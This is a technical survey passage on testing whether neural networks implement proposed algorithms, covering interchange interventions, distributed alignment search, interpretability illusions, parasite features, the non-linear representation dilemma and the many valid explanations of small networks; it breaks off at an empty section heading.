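Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell these last two apart. They discard the inputs the network gets wrong and test pairs of the remaining ones, swapping in both directions. They look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs pass. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

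Their simplest test used GPT-2 small, which they trained to evaluate a formula of the form "(P1 and P2) or Q". They deliberately began with a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a site in the seventh layer where this hypothesis had an IIA of about 0.78. In almost all the inputs in the group that passed, P1 and P2 were not both true. For those inputs the answer is Q, so a site that holds only Q looks as if it holds the answer.

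To check how well this explains the score, suppose the site holds exactly Q, and P1, P2 and Q are each true half the time. P stands for "P1 and P2".

| | Source with P false | Source with P true |
|---|---|---|
| Base with P false | 100% of swaps succeed | 50% |
| Base with P true | 50% | 100% |

P is false three quarters of the time, so the overall IIA would be about 81%, close to what Li and colleagues measured. The failures came from one missing variable, P. Li and colleagues added P to the algorithm, found a site for it with a nearly perfect IIA, and repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker site, which revealed P1. Although their initial hypothesis included none of the formula's structure, they recovered it through these steps.

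Sorting inputs by whether they fit a hypothesis is risky, because almost any hypothesis looks good once we discard enough counterexamples. The claim is more credible if we can describe the remaining inputs simply and the description holds for new ones, as it did here. Even then, a high score may be uninformative. When P is true, the answer is always "true", so we learn nothing about the site from the 100% in the bottom right of the table.

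### How many swaps are enough?

Researchers usually test a sample of swaps and report the share that succeed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for that share. If 900 out of 1,000 independently drawn swaps succeed, the simplest 95% interval in the paper runs from about 86% to 94%. Narrowing it to one percentage point either way would take about 18,400 swaps.

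These figures assume that the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance, but in practice people watch the results come in and may stop when the score looks good. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest is wider, at about 9.5 points either way after 1,000 swaps, but a more efficient version needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, provided they give those swaps less weight in the average. When Asiaee applied the method to published kinds of evaluation on GPT-2 small and on networks that read handwritten digits, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

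An interval covers only the kind of swap the researcher sampled. If each high-level variable has a 10% chance of being swapped, most tests disturb the network only slightly, while a 50% chance disturbs it much more. A network could do well on the first set of tests and badly on the second, so two papers that both report an IIA of 90% may be making different claims.

### Testing the tests

Nobody knows for certain what algorithm a large trained network runs, so it is hard to tell whether a high IIA is ever wrong. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* by using ten simulated systems with known explanations. These include a gas, a predator-prey model, a transformer compiled from a known program and the 6502 processor that Jonas and Kording studied. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level model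 and several broken versions, then tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish the correct model from the broken ones.

Measures that only compare outputs or look for correlations did poorly, and measures based on causal abstraction did best. But in six further experiments, each with a subtle planted fault, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected only two. One reason is that IIA checks only the final output, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the intermediate variables behave correctly.

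A network can score 100% on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for single swaps even when a variable in the algorithm has been matched to the wrong cell. Suppose the algorithm adds four digits by computing S = x + y, then R = S + z, then R + w. A made-up network has a cell S′ that holds x + y and a cell R′ that computes x + y + z directly from the inputs. Its output is R′ + w + (S′ − x − y), where the part in brackets is normally 0. With the digits 1, 2, 3, 4, the output is 10. Copying a value of 9 into S′ changes the output to 16, as the algorithm predicts. Swaps of R′ also succeed. But when S′ becomes 9, R′ stays at 6, whereas R in the algorithm becomes 12, so R′ doesn't hold R. Swapping both cells at once would reveal the mistake, because S has no effect on the algorithm's output once R is fixed, while S′ still affects the network's output.

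Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error, which detected all six faults. It sets several variables at once and can compare inner variables as well as outputs. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, and the explanation scores worse if this changes the result.

That last check can be too strict. In the hand-built matching network, the units G1 to G4 correspond to nothing in the circuit, but they carry the effects of B1 and B2 to the output. Overwriting them with noise would change Y, even though the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network. Before applying the check, a researcher would have to treat these units as part of the step that computes the output. The check makes more sense for components that researchers claim are irrelevant than for ones their explanation leaves out.

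The number of tests needed depends mostly on how rare the failures are. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the items in a list, and tested them against an algorithm that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. That happens in one of every fifteen lists of fifteen items. Detecting the mistake with 95% reliability took about 2.5 tests per item in the list, or fewer than 40 tests for a list of fifteen, and the size of the transformer made little difference. A mistake that affects one input in a million would need millions of random tests, unless researchers already suspected which inputs caused it.

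Méloux and colleagues built the map between each system and its explanation by hand. Their measure tests whatever map it is given, and they warn that someone could still pass the test by contriving a map to do so.

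## Which interventions count as evidence?

Software can set a network's activations to any numbers, but an interchange intervention uses only values that some input produces. A network can match an algorithm under interchange interventions but not under arbitrary ones, so a claim of implementation has to specify which interventions it covers.

Interventions that use only such values are called input-restricted. They include recursive interchange interventions, which copy values from a run where a value has already been swapped. In the algorithm that adds four digits in order, with S = x + y and R = S + z, we can copy a value of 9 for S into a run where z is 3, which makes R 12, and then copy that R into another run. Geiger and colleagues note that constructive abstraction always covers these interventions, because its maps must be defined for every value that the inputs lead to. Whether it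 covers any others depends on which other activations the maps are defined for.

### A setting that no input produces

In the hand-built matching network, no input makes both H1 and H2 positive, but we can still set both to 1 in software. We read B1 as 1 when H1 and H2 are equal, so this setting should count as "the first pair matches".

| H1, H2 | X3 and X4 | B1 as read | C in the circuit | Y | C as read from Y |
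|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Equal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Different | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit's prediction fails in the last two rows. Later layers depend only on the sum of H1 and H2, and a sum of 2 has the same effect on C here as a sum of 1, which stands for "different".

Reading (1, 1) as B1 = 0 would not rescue the circuit, because no reading works for every setting. If *a* = H1 + H2 and *b* = H3 + H4 are both positive, Y is 0 exactly when neither sum is more than 199 times the other. When *b* is 100, Y is 0 both for *a* = 1 and for *a* = 10,000, so those two values of *a* need the same reading. But when *b* is 1, Y is 0 for *a* = 1 and positive for *a* = 10,000, so they need different readings. If every setting counts, then, the circuit is not an abstraction of a network designed to implement it, at least with these groups of units.

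### Should implementation depend on states the system never enters?

Interventions that put a system into states it would never otherwise enter arguably count as evidence. A claim of implementation already covers runs that never take place, and an intervention is meant to break the usual link between a variable and its causes. It is also unclear which states never occur. A language model may enter states on next year's prompts that none of this year's test prompts produced, and a hardware fault can put a chip into a state that no input would.

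On the other hand, the circuit gives B1 only two values and doesn't specify how hardware must store them. An input of 1.4 V to a NAND gate may not count as either 0 or 1, but engineers still say the gate computes NAND. It seems reasonable to leave (1, 1) out of the map in the same way. The claim is then that the network implements the circuit over a stated range of activations. Anyone worried about faults or new prompts can make and test a stronger claim that covers a wider range.

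This restriction applies to the values we copy, but the resulting state of the whole layer may still be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two units and its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce activations outside almost any region; the exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

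Requiring the whole layer to stay in a natural state would be too strict. If a swap put a layer in exactly the state that some input produces, later layers that depend only on that layer would do what they do on that input. As with the lookup table's address cells, we would learn nothing from the output that we couldn't have learned by running that input. Researchers therefore have to allow some unnatural states and work out which ones give misleading results.

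### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way to be misled. Their toy network takes a number *x* and has three hidden units, which we can call U1, U2 and U3:

- U1 = *x*, U2 = 0 and U3 = *x*
- output = 2 × U2 + U3

The output is always *x*. U3 carries the signal. U1 also varies with the input, but it is disconnected because nothing reads it. U2 is dormant because it is always 0, though changing it would affect the output.

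We can copy the activation along a direction halfway between U1 and U2 from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1. The two runs differ along this direction only because U1 differs, but the swap changes both units by the same amount, so the hidden layer goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what we would expect if the direction stored *x*. However, U3 still holds 1, and the change in output came through U2, which the network never uses.

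Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a block of ordinary units, which seems to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the repeated name's position, one in this MLP and one in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

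| | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Swap along the DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Swap of the whole site | −8% | 123.6% |
| Answers changed by the DAS direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

The first three rows show how much of the model's preference for the right name a swap removed, so a value above 100% means the preference reversed on average. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a component disconnected from later computation, and swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The effect of the residual-stream direction depended much less on a disconnected component. The two tests differ somewhat, because the MLP's output weights leave at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions with no effect, while no direction in the residual stream is disconnected in that sense. Makelov and colleagues therefore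 counted a residual-stream direction as connected if three particular attention heads could read it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They tested U3, which both sides accept as a good direction in the toy network, by removing its disconnected part. U3 has such a part too, because raising U3 by 2 and lowering U2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a direction it should accept.

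That number depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues left it short. They expected that restoring it to full length would make the loss worse, but doing so returns the output to 5. The same is true of the direction between U1 and U2, which gives 2.6 if left short and 5 if restored. Either way, the test gives the same result for both directions, so Wu and colleagues are right that it can't identify the bad one in this network.

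They argue more generally that inputs make activations vary along many directions, and there is no reason to expect later layers to use all of them, so a faithful direction will often include a disconnected part. They also note that the toy network can be seen as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues concede a similar point, that rotating the hidden layer makes the suspicious direction look like the faithful one. They think this matters less in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix components that seem to do different jobs.

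The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues got about the same accuracies, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a swap can remove half of a slight preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component matters if swapping it reliably removes nearly half of the preference, even if that swap alone can't change the answer. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL, a larger model, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. A direction fitted this way may only support the empty hypothesis that the network returns the source's answer.

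The most persuasive evidence from Makelov and colleagues is a control in which they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and could still find an effective direction. If DAS can find such a direction whatever the weights are, finding one isn't evidence of what the MLP learned.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues classify departures from natural activations by their downstream effects. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that the experiment doesn't reveal. The swap in the toy network caused both kinds. It moved U1 from 1 to 3, which had no effect, and U2 from 0 to 2, which produced the answer. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A departure that changes an intermediate layer but not the final output undermines only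 claims about that layer.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps activations closer to natural ones, without making the swaps less accurate. But distance from natural activations isn't a reliable sign of harm. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models that did nothing on any of the benchmark prompts. They could switch these pathways off to see which successful interventions relied on them.

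On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than guessing at telling genuine successes from those through a planted pathway. They scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose planted pathways pushed units outside their natural ranges, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task depended mainly on those pathways.

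As an alternative, they hold the units downstream of an intervention within the ranges seen on ordinary runs with the same output, and measure how much of the effect disappears. In the toy network, U2 is always 0 on ordinary runs, and holding it there brings the output back from 5 to 1. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed units out of their ranges. It did much worse, at 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, when each unit stayed in its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

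Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural ranges. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions in Qwen2.5-7B most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its successful interventions on subject-verb agreement relied on such units. These figures can't include pathways that stay within the natural ranges.

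### Parasite features

The dormant unit in the toy network never varies on ordinary inputs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same trick works with a direction that the network constantly uses for something else.

They imagine a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". A direction in one of its layers controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron to that layer that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But an alignment map can pick out a direction at 45° to both the new neuron and the verb direction. Copying the activation along this direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man pushes the verb towards the plural, so the model wrongly appears to use gender to choose the verb.

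Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. Real models don't need an added neuron, because their activations already separate inputs by many properties that a given task doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can link such a property to an unrelated output under three assumptions:

- **Steering.** There is a direction along which a large enough push one way gives one output, and a large enough push the other way gives the other.
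- **Discrimination.** There is a direction along which inputs with the property are clearly separate from inputs without it.
- **Sufficient separation.** Inputs of the same class lie close together along the discriminating direction, compared with how far activations are from the point where the output changes. The two directions also can't be parallel.

The last assumption is needed because the map turns differences along the discriminating direction into pushes along the steering direction. Suppose that, along the discriminating direction, one class lies within 0.1 of −1 and the other within 0.1 of +1. Inputs from different classes then differ by at least 1.8, and inputs from the same class by at most 0.2. The map can amplify these differences until every swap between classes changes the output. Swaps within a class then produce pushes at most a ninth as large, which have no effect. A rotation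 can't amplify these differences, so Sutter and colleagues need stricter assumptions to prove the result for rotations.

The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary runs, because copying an activation into its own run changes nothing. This matters for the first experiment by Sutter and colleagues, which used Pythia-1b and sentences such as "The man next to the counter". The proposed algorithm writes "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. The experiment used a map made of a rotation followed by a linear stretch of two coordinates, only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. With this map, swapping gender strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs in sentences not used to train it. In GPT-2 medium, a plain rotation did just as well and raised the odds of the intended verb roughly twelvefold. But these models don't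 write "are" after "the woman" on ordinary runs, so comparing outputs first would have ruled out the algorithm.

Their second experiment is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible and gives the right answers. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes the hypothesis that language models also have a carry variable. If Llama-3.1-8B does, then copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map could produce this change where plain rotations failed.

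Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace the map had found in layer 20. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. A carry occurs in 45 of the 100 pairs of final digits, so if Llama had depended on this subspace for the carry, removing it should have caused far more errors. The result isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

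A further check weakens the evidence for the carry variable. Maps of the same kind, trained to change the sum by some other number whenever the carry changed, worked at least 96.6% of the time for every number from 1 to 9. By the standard used for the carry variable, Llama would also implement an algorithm in which carrying adds 7.

### The orthogonality diagnostic

Sutter and colleagues also propose a way to spot a parasite feature from its geometry. They move randomly chosen prompts to points all over the two-dimensional plane left by their map and record how the output changes at each point. Then they mark where the prompts lie on ordinary runs.

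For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular prompts lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts lie in the region that produces plural ones. The same direction separates the prompts and changes the output. For the carry variable, both kinds of prompt lie in a central region where the output doesn't change. One diagonal of the plane separates them, and the output changes along the other, perpendicular diagonal.

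The exact angle probably matters less than the position of the prompts, because a linear stretch can change angles. But it can't make parallel directions diverge, so a faithful feature should still look aligned. The diagnostic can also miss some parasite features, because their two directions need not be at right angles, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

### What would show that the network uses the variable?

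An intervention is evidence of the network's own algorithm only if its effect passes through steps the network normally relies on to do the task. Copying values from real inputs isn't enough, because every parasite feature passes that test. Success on new inputs isn't enough either, though Wu and colleagues are right to require it.

Removing the feature gives more direct evidence, provided the researcher removes the right thing. In the toy network, deleting the activation along the direction between U1 and U2 turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 0. This makes the direction seem essential, but the output fell only because the deletion changed U2. Deleting U1 and U2 together leaves the output at 5. Sutter and colleagues avoided this mistake by removing the whole plane. A good experiment would combine such a test with Liu and Chen's check on later units, and repeat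 the search on random weights and on algorithms that nobody believes the network implements.

No existing test catches everything. A parasite feature can use a steering direction that is active on ordinary inputs, so the altered activations may look natural and the later units may stay within their usual ranges. Liu and Chen's downstream check is weakest in this case.

Researchers also disagree about what follows when a feature fails these tests. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the feature is unfaithful to the network's computation. But the inert gender neuron resembles D1, which had no effect on the output of the second circuit for the matching task, and Geiger and colleagues were inclined to count that circuit as an implementation anyway. They could say the same about Llama and the carry variable if the map worked for every swap, and add that this implementation does little to explain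 how Llama adds.

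## Does every neural network implement every algorithm?

The map that seemed to find a carry variable in Llama was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow any invertible map, then, under five assumptions, for any algorithm there is a map that makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts.

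The result covers only algorithms for the task that the network already performs, because the proof fixes how we read the inputs and outputs. The algorithm's inputs are the network's inputs, and its output is the answer that the network ranks highest. A chess network therefore doesn't implement a thermostat. The maps also can't mix activations from different layers. Within those limits, the result still covers swaps of several variables at once, and values copied from runs that already contain a swap.

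### The five assumptions

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, meaning that we could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. This holds for text, and for images of a fixed size. It fails for a network whose inputs can be any real numbers.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights has this property with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.
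3. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations makes that output the clear winner. A language model can break this rule in theory, because its last layer has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, but earlier research found that this rarely happens in practice.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables needs its own unit, a variable that depends on another needs a unit in a later layer, and every layer needs at least one unit to spare.
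5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary run.

The second assumption fails for the hand-built matching network, whose hidden units take the same values on some inputs for which the rewired circuit's first inner gate must take different values. An invertible map cannot recover information that a layer has lost, so the rewired circuit is not an abstraction of that network even with unrestricted layer-by-layer maps. In trained networks, different inputs rarely produce exactly the same hidden values.

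The fourth assumption excludes algorithms with long chains of steps. For example, an algorithm with ten inner variables, each of which depends on the one before, won't fit into a network with six hidden layers. A large language model has enough layers for most algorithms that researchers propose.

The proof encodes the whole input in a single new coordinate, which is possible with real numbers. But a chip that rounds each number to 16 bits can represent only 65,536 values per coordinate, so the map would have to spread this information over several coordinates.

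### How the map does the work

A toy network shows the idea of the proof. The network computes whether two bits, x and y, are equal, and its last hidden layer has two units. H1 is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ. H2 is 2x + y, which has a different value for each input. The network outputs 1 if H1 is above 0.5, so H2 has no effect on the output.

The proposed algorithm copies x into a variable V and then checks whether V equals y. This looks like a bad description of the layer, since the network has finished comparing the bits by then.

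We redescribe the layer with two new coordinates, P and Q. On ordinary runs, the map sets both to the input's label. The input (0, 1) becomes P = 1 and Q = 1, and the input (1, 1) becomes P = 3 and Q = 3. We read V from P, taking V to be 0 if P is 0 or 1 and 1 if P is 2 or 3. We read y from Q, the spare coordinate.

Suppose the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 1, and we copy P from the source. This gives P = 3 and Q = 1, a combination that no input produces, so we can choose which values of H1 and H2 it stands for. The algorithm now has V = 1 and y = 1, so it outputs 1. We therefore let the combination stand for H1 = 1 and H2 = 131, a state that no input produces and that makes the network output 1.

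For each of the eleven other mixed combinations, we set H1 to the algorithm's answer and H2 to 100 + 10P + Q, so that no two combinations share a state and every swap succeeds.

A rival algorithm copies y into a variable W and compares W with x. The same swap sets W = 1 and x = 0, so the algorithm should output 0. We keep P and Q, read W from P, and let P = 3 and Q = 1 stand for a different state.

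| | P | Q | H1 | H2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source run (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After the swap, with the map for V | 3 | 1 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| After the swap, with the map for W | 3 | 1 | 0 | 131 | 0 |

The network is the same in the last two rows, and only the map has changed. The map, not the network, runs the whole algorithm. It works out the answer from V and y, or from W and x, and writes it into H1. With the lookup table for sums, the map only had to add two digits.

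The full proof uses the same trick for a countably infinite list of inputs, which gives only countably many mixed combinations. If one setting of the activations gives an output the strictly highest score, so do all the settings close enough to it. There are uncountably many of those, so there are always enough spare states. The proof then repeats the construction in each layer that holds one of the algorithm's variables. Because no layer loses information, the spare coordinate still identifies the input and any earlier swaps.

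### Maps that researchers can learn

Nobody could write such a map down for a real network, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps from data. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) with three kinds of map. The simplest only selected units, the next was a rotation, and the most flexible was a reversible neural network. They measured interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs of inputs.

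They first tested a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on hierarchical equality, the matching task with random vectors as objects. With rotations, the algorithms that compare objects fitted the first two layers much better than the third. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer. A researcher who used only rotations would naturally conclude that the network stores the comparisons early and then merges them.

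In a further experiment, networks were given three pairs of objects and had to judge whether the objects match in the middle pair and in at least one other pair. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then asks whether either is true. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair matches, then asks whether both are true. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to run one of these algorithms in their second layer, so the right answer was known, and then tested for both.

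With rotations, the right algorithm got a perfect score in that layer and the wrong one scored about 0.75 or 0.65, depending on which algorithm the network had learned. With non-linear maps, the gap almost vanished. The networks solved the task more than 99.9% of the time, so a failure to learn it doesn't explain the result. I think this is the most damaging of the experiments, because researchers could no longer use a practical test to identify an algorithm that had been deliberately put in the network.

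For the algorithm that just stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues looked for two inputs with the same activations, which would have broken the second assumption, and found none among 1,280,000. They attribute the low IIA to the reversible network being too small to learn the map. When trained on 1,280,000 examples, it never got above 55% even on its training data, but it got above 99% when trained on only 1,000, few enough to memorise.

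The trained network also makes the first object hard to recover. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same pattern of matches were about 0.0003 apart, and the closest with different patterns were 0.015 apart. The information is still there, but the map would have to magnify these tiny differences to use it.

Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the maps are strikingly hard to find, and say that reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn them. That is true for this algorithm but not for the two that compare objects.

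### Networks that can't do the task

The experiments also included networks that break the theorem's fifth assumption. With the most flexible map, the best of five runs on an untrained network for hierarchical equality had an IIA above 80%.

The results for language models were starker. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues used, in which the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm records in one inner variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learn this task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with all four models when their weights were still random. For the two smaller models, the alignment scores were lower after training than before.

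A network that doesn't compute the answer can still pass the test because every swap sends the activations through the map, which can compute the answer from them and produce a state that makes the network output it. Ordinary runs don't use the map, so the random network performs at chance. By the definition of abstraction, then, these networks don't implement the algorithm, and comparing their ordinary outputs with the algorithm's would have shown this immediately.

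The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, and it establishes an exact match for them under every input-restricted intervention. The experiments establish only approximate matches on sampled swaps, but they also show that ordinary training can find some of these maps, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Inputs that the map has not seen

Proving that the map exists doesn't provide a way to find it. Constructing the map in the proof requires complete knowledge of the network and of every possible input, and the map handles each mixed combination separately. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. A researcher who learns a map from a sample of inputs has no guarantee that it will work for other inputs.

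Their learned maps worked on new sentences, but those sentences reused names from the training data. When they tested the 410-million-parameter model with entirely new names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random network. For the trained network, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. Success on new names thus distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't. It may not distinguish between two algorithms for the same task, because in the networks with a known algorithm, the maps for the wrong algorithm also worked on new inputs.

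The results also varied between training runs. Among five other versions of the 410-million-parameter model, one never learned the task. Another learned it, but none of the maps the researchers tried fit that model. They suspect they hadn't tuned the map's training well enough.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

A researcher who allows only rotations will miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly, as some small recurrent networks do, but allowing every map lets them find whatever algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and say there is no principled way to balance the map's complexity against accuracy.

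Interpretability researchers have faced a version of this problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property by itself, so its success reveals little about the network. Interventions have the same problem when the map is powerful enough to do the computation in place of the network. Researchers had hoped interventions would avoid it, because they test what the network uses as well as what it stores.

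One result does seem to favour rotations. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before that point, whereas the score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues admit that this inclines them towards linear maps but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may itself learn part of the task.

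### Why counterfactuals don't block the argument

Geiger and colleagues describe the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it applies to an account that includes the causal and counterfactual conditions meant to block his.

Those conditions blocked Putnam's argument about the rock because he couldn't control how the rock behaved on other occasions. A network that solves the task already behaves correctly on every input, so it meets the counterfactual condition before anyone chooses a map. Only the condition on internal interventions remains, but the map determines what physically happens when we "set V to 1", so whoever chooses the map also chooses the physical interventions. In the proof, these are chosen to suit the algorithm, much as Putnam chose his labels to suit the run.

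Chalmers's requirement that each component have its own region would prevent this, since P and Q are both spread over H1 and H2, but it would also exclude networks like the one for AND.

In another way, the new result is weaker than Putnam's. It doesn't apply to rocks or walls, which don't solve the task, or to algorithms with more steps in a row than the network has layers. For example, placing queens on a chessboard would not be enough to make a network count as running an algorithm that takes exponentially many steps.

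Geiger and colleagues also suggest a more positive reading of the theorem. They compare it to results such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's from 1970, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually welcome such results because they show that successful behaviour guarantees a certain internal structure. The proof could also serve as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm.

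The toy network makes this less attractive. Someone with the map for V can control the output by setting V, but only because the map overwrites H1. They could have overwritten H1 without thinking about V, so the algorithm contributes nothing to their control.

### Many explanations of one small network

The problem also arises with less flexible maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, matched algorithms with groups of ordinary units, without any rotation, and still found many explanations per network. Their networks were small enough to check every possibility. One computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units.

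They first took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might store their variables. They found 159 ways of matching variables to units with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Then they started from the network and found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that compute XOR by themselves. They assigned a logic gate to each unit in a circuit in every way that fitted its activations, which gave 45,543 interpretations, about 536 per circuit.

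The second number makes the problem look worse than it is, because these interpretations only have to fit ordinary runs. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. Two of them assign the same gates to all four hidden units and differ only in the output, which is "not A" in one and "B and not A" in the other, where A and B are the last two hidden units. These rules give different results only when A and B are both 0, which never happens on an ordinary run. Copying A's 0 from one run and B's 0 from another would create that case and show which rule fits better. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, since they had already passed interchange interventions, although only on one variable at a time.

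Without flexible maps, however, most algorithms fail the test. Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain length on that second network, and only four fitted perfectly. The test is informative because it ruled out most of the candidates, even though it didn't narrow them to one.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

| | Two units per hidden layer | Five units per hidden layer |
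|---|---|---|
| Median number of circuit interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of perfect matches with an algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of matches and interpretations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

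Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that a network can have more than one explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique one, just as physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's and get the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, take the second view. They hold that alignment with an algorithm is necessary for a network to implement it, but not sufficient. Under the definition that Geiger, Harding and Icard propose, a network implements an algorithm if it aligns exactly with it through a permitted map, so the definition is compatible with Sun and Toneva's view only if it permits fewer maps.

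## What more should a mapping have to satisfy?

Anyone who thinks the permissive definition admits too much has to say which maps to reject. Two small networks from earlier make good test cases. The network for AND held its two inputs rotated by 20°, and rotating them back recovered the algorithm's variables. The other network reported whether two bits, x and y, were equal. Its unit H1 already held the answer, and its unit H2 held a label that affected nothing. Yet under a contrived map, it counted as a network that copies x into a variable V and then compares V with y. A sensible requirement should accept the rotation and reject the map for V.

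### Leaving the definition as it is

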